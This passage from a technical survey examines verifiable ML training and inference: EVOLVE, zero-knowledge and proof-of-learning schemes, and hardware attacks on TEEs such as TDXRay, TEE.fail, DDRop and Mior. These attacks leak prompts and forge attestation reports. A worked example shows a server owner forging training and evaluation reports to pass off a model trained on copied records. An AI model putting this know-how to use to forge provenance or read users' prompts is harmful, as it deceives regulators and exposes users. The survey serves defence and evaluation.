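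*Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with a system called EVOLVE. For example, a virtual machine might hold a large model and a small one, and an attacker could make the small one answer a customer who asked for the large one. The launch measurement is the same whichever model answers, because both belong to the approved software.

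EVOLVE changes the program when the developer compiles it. Most instructions that write to memory now go through a monitor in the virtual machine's firmware, as do calls whose destination the program chooses while running. The monitor knows which part of memory belongs to each model and which model the customer requested. It keeps four flags:

- **Begin** becomes 1 when the requested operation starts.
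- **Finish** becomes 1 when the operation returns.
- **Memory writes** starts at 1 and becomes 0 if code tries to overwrite the input, the monitor or the flags, or if code outside the requested operation writes to the output.
- **Indirect calls** starts at 1 and becomes 0 if the program tries to jump into the monitor's private code or into another model's code.

The signed report contains the input, the output, the challenge and the flags. The customer rejects the answer unless all four flags are 1. In the example, the small model's attempt to write the answer sets the third flag to 0. The models can share a library, because the monitor treats the library as part of whichever model is running.

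Chantasantitam and colleagues formally verified the functions that make these decisions, but not the whole monitor. The rules protect the input, output and flags, but do not forbid writes to the weights. If the weights are in writable memory, a bug could therefore let the requested program overwrite its own model while all four flags stay at 1.

On average, requests took 1.07 times as long for decision trees and 2.13 times as long for small neural networks. Each monitored write takes about half a microsecond, which adds up when a network does little computation between writes. In the worst case, running the model alone took 6.95 times as long. The paper calls the end-to-end overhead negligible, but that comparison includes about three seconds for starting the virtual machine. On a server that starts once and answers thousands of requests, the slowdown would affect every request, although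 it never exceeded 2 milliseconds in these tests.

The largest model in the tests took up 29 MB, while the weights of a language model with 8 billion parameters take up about 550 times as much. EVOLVE also runs programs directly on the firmware, without the operating system that NVIDIA's drivers need. The monitor cannot detect what a GPU writes to its own memory. EVOLVE could eventually supplement Atlas or *PAL*M*, but it cannot yet protect the workloads those systems handle.

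### Proofs that do not need a TEE

A zero-knowledge proof lets a verifier check that a computation produced a certain result without seeing the secret inputs. The verifier has to trust the mathematics and the software that implements it, but not a chip maker. The main obstacle is the time proofs take and their size. For logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of model, Chantasantitam and colleagues cite proofs that take 518 to 4,200 times as long as the training. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) cites 72 seconds and a 350 MB proof for a single pass over about 262,000 records.

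Kaizen, a 2024 system for proving that a neural network was trained correctly, makes each proof cover both the current training step and the validity of the previous proof. *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (2023) explains that this combines the proofs for a whole run into one. Kaizen takes about 15 minutes per step for an image model with 10 million parameters, so 10,000 steps would take more than 100 days. *zkDL* (2023) reports less than a second per step on a GPU for an eight-layer network of the same size. The two times are not directly comparable because the networks and methods differ, and both models are tiny by current standards.

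*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids the computation needed to prove the training by proving a test result instead. The developer commits to the weights by publishing a value that fixes them without revealing them. The auditor chooses the test questions only after this commitment, so the developer cannot tune the model to them. The developer then runs the model and proves that the committed weights produced the score. This took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, and checking the proof took less than half a second. These times cover the model's main operations, which Liang and colleagues measured separately.

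The proof could replace a TEE in an audit when the weights are secret but the questions are not. The developer sees the questions, so the auditor needs new ones each time, whereas an attestable audit keeps its questions hidden. The method also does not show which data the developer trained on, although the paper's title refers to "proof of training".

Proof-of-learning takes a cheaper approach. In the scheme proposed in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), the developer saves the weights at regular intervals and notes which examples it used in between. A verifier starts from one saved copy W(t), repeats k steps to get W′, and accepts if

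distance(W′, W(t + k)) ≤ δ

The tolerance δ allows for rounding differences between machines. The scheme needs no special hardware, but the verifier has to see the data and weights. It relies on the assumption that faking such a history takes as much work as training.

That assumption turned out to be false. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) showed that someone who has stolen a model can fabricate the saved copies and make small changes to the training examples so that each copy appears to lead to the next. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) found attacks that needed less computation and worked across different settings of the check, and concluded that nobody can prove such a scheme secure without a better theory of how neural networks learn.

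Later designs change what the verifier has to assume. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) aims to make cheating unprofitable instead of impossible. Checking 50 of 1,000 training stages took 6.1% of the training time, but a developer who fakes only a few stages may escape detection. *Optimistic Verifiable Training* controls rounding differences so that an auditor can reproduce the training accurately. The paper reports that its method is about 220 times as efficient as Kaizen, but customers have to trust the auditor, who also sees the data.

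| Method | Whom or what the verifier must trust | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation by a TEE | The chip makers and the approved software | 6% more time for training GPT-2, on top of the TEE's own overhead |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | The cryptography and its implementation | About 15 minutes per step for a 10-million-parameter model (Kaizen) |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a test result | The cryptography and its implementation | 41 to 131 seconds for the main operations (Liang and colleagues) |
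| Proof-of-learning | The disproved assumption that faking is as hard as training | Repeating part of the training |
| Repetition by an auditor | The auditor | Repeating the training |

For large models, attestation is currently the only method that covers training with tolerable overhead and without showing the data to an auditor. But anyone who can forge a TEE's report can forge a link in the chain. A developer can reduce this risk by using different methods for different links. Laminator's verifier, for example, can accept zero-knowledge proofs alongside TEE reports.

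### The links still missing

A chain of attestations covers data only from the first hash onward, so a verifier still has to rely on a signing camera, a hospital or one of Laminator's certifiers to establish where the data came from. More detailed records do not remove this limit. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) introduces FG-Trac, which records how a training run used individual examples and how they influenced the model. This would help a patient find out whether the hospital used a particular scan, but not whether the scan's label was right. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) similarly uses provenance records to show which datasets a developer was allowed to use, and separate cryptographic proofs to show which batches it did use.

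Nobody has yet taken one model through a whole chain of attestations at a realistic scale. *PAL*M* measured its operations separately and on different models, for example training GPT-2 but fine-tuning Llama 3.1. Atlas followed BERT from fine-tuning to deployment, starting with a model that others had trained.

Chains that span chip makers are also untested. Duddu and colleagues designed their format to mix reports from different TEEs, and *PAL*M* already combines evidence from Intel and NVIDIA in one report, but all four prototypes use Intel processors. If a supplier prepares data on AMD chips and a developer trains on Intel's, the verifier needs both companies' certificates and a separate list of approved measurements for each platform. It also has to trust both companies, because one forged report can hide a swapped file.

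Training across many machines is the hardest link to add. The multiset hash helps with the data, because the results from separate machines can be multiplied together. In the earlier example, one machine could read the records with values 5 and 7 and report 35, while another reads the third record and reports 11. Multiplying these as before gives 82, the hash of the full dataset. But the machines also exchange gradients throughout training, and a matching dataset hash does not show that every machine computed its gradients correctly. *PAL*M* and Atlas both leave distributed training to future work, so neither can yet attest the training of a frontier model.

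## Attacks on the hardware and what they do to the guarantees

A chain of attestations is only as reliable as the hardware that signs it. Researchers have attacked that hardware to extract information about what a TEE is computing, such as a user's prompt, and to forge attestation reports, usually by stealing a key that signs them. A leak mainly harms the stage where it happens, but someone who can forge reports can fake evidence for any stage.

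### Memory accesses that reveal a prompt

Encryption hides the contents of memory but not which parts of it a program uses. The 2018 paper on Privado, an SGX system for running neural networks, showed that an attacker who watched the memory accesses could tell which class a network had predicted for an encrypted image 97% of the time on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 71% on CIFAR-10.

Intel designed TDX to make such observation harder, but *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) showed that a host can still track which 64-byte blocks of memory a TDX virtual machine accesses. The host needs only its normal control of the server's software. All three generations of Xeon server chips tested were vulnerable.

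The main target was the tokenizer, which looks up each piece of a prompt in a table whose entries stay at fixed places in memory. If "tumour" is in one block and "healthy" in another, the host can tell which word a doctor typed without decrypting either block. A confidential GPU does not help, because tokenization normally runs on the CPU.

The attack recovered 287 of 500 one-sentence questions exactly from a server running Llama 3.2 and 316 from one running Gemma 3. In a second test, with made-up customer profiles, it obtained complete credit card details in 79.2% of cases with Llama 3.2 and 93.6% with Gemma 3. The host must first locate the table, which took about six hours and thousands of its own prompts for Llama 3.2. It must repeat this whenever the program restarts, but until then it can read each new prompt from a single observation. The test server had one processor core, and a busy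 service may be harder to follow.

*SparSEEty* (Jo, Park and colleagues, 2026) recovered answers as well as prompts from PowerInfer, which speeds up language models by skipping the weights of neurons that are inactive for the current token. The weights PowerInfer reads therefore depend on the text. The host watches which of 100 neurons in the first layer activate and looks for words that would activate the same ones.

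The recovered text scored above 0.95 on BLEU, a 0-to-1 measure of overlap between two texts, and the monitoring slowed the model by 3.7% to 7.2%. The attacker needs a copy of the base model but never has to query the service. A private LoRA adapter did not prevent the attack, although the host then had to watch 400 neurons. The attack works only against software that skips weights, and Jo and colleagues tested it on models running on a CPU.

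Some leaks do not require control of the host. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, November 2026) describes an attack by an ordinary customer who rents another GPU in the same server. By timing reads of their own memory, this customer could estimate the length of a neighbour's answers and often tell whether the neighbour's model had refused a request. The attack worked when the model constantly moved data to main memory, but not against a production system that did so in short bursts. The study covers ordinary servers, so its results may not carry over to confidential ones.

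### Patterns in the encrypted data

The encrypted data can also give information away. Server TEEs encrypt memory deterministically:

ciphertext = E(key, address, data)

The same data at the same address always produce the same ciphertext. If a program switches a value between 0 and 1, an observer sees two ciphertexts alternating and, after working out which is which, can read every later change. HyperTheft, a 2024 attack, used such patterns to extract a model's weights from a TEE. *Heracles* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2025) shows that a malicious hypervisor can move a virtual machine's encrypted pages to chosen addresses and compare the resulting ciphertexts. This attack leaked passwords and cryptographic keys from SEV-SNP machines.

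Newer AMD chips have a feature called ciphertext hiding, which can stop the hypervisor from reading the ciphertext. Asad and colleagues consider this channel closed when the feature is on, but older chips remain exposed. TDX similarly returns a fixed pattern when the host tries to read private memory.

Neither measure protects data already decrypted inside the processor. *SKYFALL* describes an attack on AMD processors that extracts data left in the cache, including data from SEV-SNP machines. The attacker needs privileged software on the host but no access to the encrypted memory.

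### Stealing an attestation key from the memory bus

Ciphertext hiding stops software from reading the encrypted data, but someone who can open the server can still record that data on its way to the memory chips. The attacker places a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a memory module and the motherboard. Researchers once put the price of such a set-up at about $170,000. In autumn 2025, three attacks showed that it could be far cheaper. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the first two at $50 to $1,000.

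WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, recorded traffic to older DDR4 memory and recovered an SGX attestation key. It took less than 45 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an analysis by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual.

Battering RAM, by KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, uses a device that redirects memory accesses, which made it possible to read and write SGX-protected memory. The device cost less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven. After an earlier redirection attack, BadRAM, AMD made its firmware check for redirected addresses when a machine starts. Battering RAM gets past such checks because it can start redirecting after they have run.

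The third attack, *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), extended WireTap to DDR5 memory and TDX. SGX and TDX reports both depend on a key unique to each chip and certified by Intel. An Intel enclave holds this key, but its memory has the same deterministic encryption as everything else. The researchers recovered the key by watching a single signing operation, with equipment that cost less than $1,000. They could then sign a report with any contents, on any computer. The Ritual engineer notes that one forged report contained nonsensical measurements and still received Intel's highest trust status.

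On AMD, by contrast, the team recovered a signing key from a program inside a virtual machine, even with ciphertext hiding on. They did not obtain the key that AMD's Secure Processor uses to sign attestation reports.

SGX on personal computers could detect when an attacker replayed old data, and its encryption was not deterministic. Intel gave up both properties to raise the limit on protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB, which created this weakness. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them it could not fix the encryption with a microcode update, so existing chips will keep the flaw.

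*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) exploits the missing replay protection. Its interposer discards selected writes to memory, so the processor later reads an old value that still decrypts correctly. On TDX, the researchers used this to put a protected virtual machine into debug mode and forge attestation reports. Earlier DDR5 interposers were bulky and needed the memory to run more slowly, but this one works at full speed and takes minutes to install. The attacker also needs control of the server's software (The Hacker News, *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing*, 2026).

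### Forging AMD reports without touching the server

Another attack from September 2026 needs no physical access. When an SEV-SNP server starts, the Secure Processor sets up the table of page ownership. *Mior* (2026) describes how a malicious host can divert the Secure Processor's reads and writes to a device the attacker controls. The start-up checks pass, but critical memory protections are never set up. The hypervisor can then read and change a virtual machine's memory and forge valid attestation reports.

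This was not the first forgery on AMD hardware. Asad and colleagues mention that researchers had combined firmware flaws in the first SEV-SNP chips to extract the secret behind the chips' attestation keys.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Hardware | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDXRay | Control of the host's software | Intel TDX | Prompts |
| SparSEEty | The same, plus a copy of the base model | Intel TDX | Prompts and answers |
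| Heracles | Control of the hypervisor | AMD SEV-SNP | Passwords, keys and other memory contents |
| SKYFALL | Privileged software on the host | AMD SEV-SNP | Data left in the processor's cache |
| WireTap | An interposer | Intel SGX with DDR4 | An attestation key |
| Battering RAM | An interposer | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Access to protected memory |
| TEE.fail | An interposer | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Intel attestation keys; keys of programs on AMD |
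| DDRop | An interposer and control of the host's software | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Forged TDX reports; interference with AMD machines |
| Mior | Control of the host's software | AMD SEV-SNP | Access to protected memory and forged reports |

### Borrowing another machine's GPU report

Chuang and colleagues also used their forged TDX reports to get around NVIDIA's attestation. They took a genuine report from a confidential GPU in another computer and presented it as their own. They then ran a language model chat service without any TEE, while both the processor and the GPU appeared to pass attestation.

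This was possible because the GPU's report describes the GPU's own firmware and settings. The verifier relies on software in the virtual machine to request that report from the GPU that the virtual machine is connected to. A genuine processor report lets the verifier check that the right software made the request. If the processor's report is forged, that software may not be running, and the attacker can forward the verifier's request to any confidential GPU they can access.

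In this case, a single stolen Intel key was enough to defeat a customer's check of reports from two chip makers, because the attacker could borrow the non-Intel report.

### What one forged report does to a chain

A leak during inference exposes the prompts, but the reports about preparation and training remain valid. If the leak includes the weights, an attacker may be able to reconstruct training data from them, so the leak can also expose data from earlier stages.

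Forged reports affect the whole chain. In the hospital's pipeline, the training report linked prepared data with the hash 7c20 to a model with the hash b95e, and the evaluation report gave that model a score of 91%. Suppose the server's owner has a stolen key and wants to pass off another model, e6a3, which was trained on secretly copied records. The owner can sign two new reports:

R₂′ = Sign(P₂, H = 7c20, H = e6a3)
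R₃′ = Sign(P₃, H = e6a3, H = 04d8, 91%)

The signatures are valid, the programs are on the approved list, and the hashes match from one report to the next. The regulator accepts the chain even though neither program ever processed this model.

The owner can also backdate the reports. A transparency log makes this harder, because a backdated record would first appear in the log well after its stated date. But the log does not help if the owner already had the key on that date and added false records then.

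An attacker can also use a forged report to obtain the key from the hospital's key server and decrypt the scans. The attestation key needed to forge the report can be stolen from a different server, so the attacker does not have to attack the machine that the hospital rented.

Some leaks also make forgery possible. Atlas and Laminator can sign records with keys generated inside a TEE. An attacker who extracts such a key, as Chuang and colleagues did from a program on AMD hardware, can forge records for that stage without the chip maker's key.

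### When the host itself is the suspect

Intel and AMD treat interposers as outside the scope of their protection. Intel (2025) did not plan to list WireTap or Battering RAM as vulnerabilities, and said a 2021 publication had already described the limits of its memory encryption. The company kept to that position in its *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigations.

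This is a reasonable position for a hospital that rents a machine from a large cloud provider. To use an interposer there, an attacker has to get equipment past guards and access controls, install it in the right server and remove it later. The Ritual engineer argues that this would be hard to do without leaving traces or alerting a whistleblower, and that a secret legal demand to the provider would be quieter.

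The guarantee is much weaker when the machine's owner is the party under suspicion. In some blockchain networks, anyone could join with their own computer if it passed attestation. After the 2025 attacks, every network that published a response either already had other admission controls or added them. The same problem arises when an AI developer uses its own servers to prove to a regulator how it trained a model. The developer has unlimited time with the hardware and a motive to cheat, and the equipment for an attack costs less than a single GPU.

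Products that exclude interposers from their threat models offer less protection than the Confidential Computing Consortium's 2022 analysis would lead customers to expect. The exclusion also doesn't cover Mior, which relies on a malicious hypervisor, a threat SEV-SNP is supposed to resist.

### Making memory accesses independent of the data

Developers can stop some leaks by making programs data-oblivious, as Ohrimenko and colleagues did for joint training in SGX. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) recommends this kind of defence and leaves it to the software inside the TEE. AMD reviewed the research for its own products, and AMD's *TDXRay* classes the techniques as known and out of scope.

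Hornetz and colleagues tested a tokenizer table with uniform accesses. Lookups took 53 to 369 times as long but still only microseconds per token, so a prompt of 1,000 tokens would need milliseconds, a small delay for a service that takes seconds to answer. This defense protects only the tokenizer. To stop SparSEEty in the same way, a server would have to read all the weights for every token and lose the speed it gained by skipping some.

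Hardware changes would protect more programs at once. Hornetz and colleagues suggest that processors separate the host's cache entries from the virtual machine's, so that one no longer pushes out the other. They also want customers to be able to disable the function that lets a host block individual pages, which many virtual machines do not need. In the meantime, software inside the virtual machine could watch for the unusual number of page faults that the attack causes.

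Intel recommends defending against interposers with an integrity mode available on its fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors. The mode adds protection against attacks that redirect memory, such as Battering RAM, but it does not hide repeated ciphertexts from a device that only records them.

### Tying a report to a machine and a place

The GPU's report could include a value that links it to one virtual machine, so that attackers could no longer borrow a report from someone else's GPU. This would not be enough by itself, because an attacker with a stolen Intel key could still connect their own confidential GPU to an unprotected computer and read the data there before encryption.

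Attaching an attestation report to an encrypted connection has also proved difficult. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden led a study of seven ways to do this. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that none of them stopped an attacker from diverting a customer's connection to a compromised machine after the customer had verified a genuine one. The protocol checks which software is running but not which server the customer has reached. The flaw affects Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp, among other systems.

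Evidence of location would address both problems more directly. Flashbots, a blockchain research organisation, points out that an ordinary attestation report would look the same from a guarded data centre and from somebody's basement. Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026), in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, propose a signed statement that a particular Intel machine belongs to a named owner, such as a cloud provider. The verifier checks the machine's identity in this statement against the one in the attestation report.

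Such a statement would let the verifier detect a report signed with a key from an attacker's own server, but not one signed with a key stolen from a machine in the provider's data centre, because that machine does belong to the provider. The verifier also has to trust whoever signs the statement.

The proposal is still at an early stage. Benny_Intel, a moderator on Intel's forum, says the first version of the company's software for it only extracts machines' identities. Microsoft and Amazon already sign evidence that a machine is in their cloud, but the Ritual engineer found no equivalent from Google for ordinary TDX and SEV-SNP machines. A project called Proof of Cloud sends people to check where individual processors are, which is slow for a large fleet.

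A customer can also accept reports only from a short list of known machines. Suppose thieves have the keys of one chip in 10,000, and the thefts are unrelated to the customer's choice of machines. A customer who accepts 20 machines has a 0.2% chance of including at least one with stolen keys, while one who accepts 50,000 has a 99.3% chance. The short list does not help if the suspected attacker owns the machines on it.

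### Recovering after a theft

Once someone discovers that a key was stolen, verifiers can reject it. On Intel machines, the owner can also do a factory reset, which gives the machine a new identity. According to the Ritual engineer, ownership statements for the old identity then no longer apply. In Bronk and colleagues' design, however, the statements have no built-in way to be revoked, so they remain valid until they expire. The default period in Intel's software is five years, and Bronk and colleagues recommend shorter periods.

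Rejecting a key also casts doubt on the honest reports that the machine signed before the theft. If the hospital put its training report in a transparency log in March and the theft happened in June, the regulator can still accept the report, because the log shows that it predates the theft. But nobody may know when the theft happened. In *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*, a question on Intel's forum, Elod points out that an attacker could take the key from a second-hand processor months or years before a company installs it. If the regulator cannot rule out a theft before March, the hospital has to repeat the training on a machine with a new identity.
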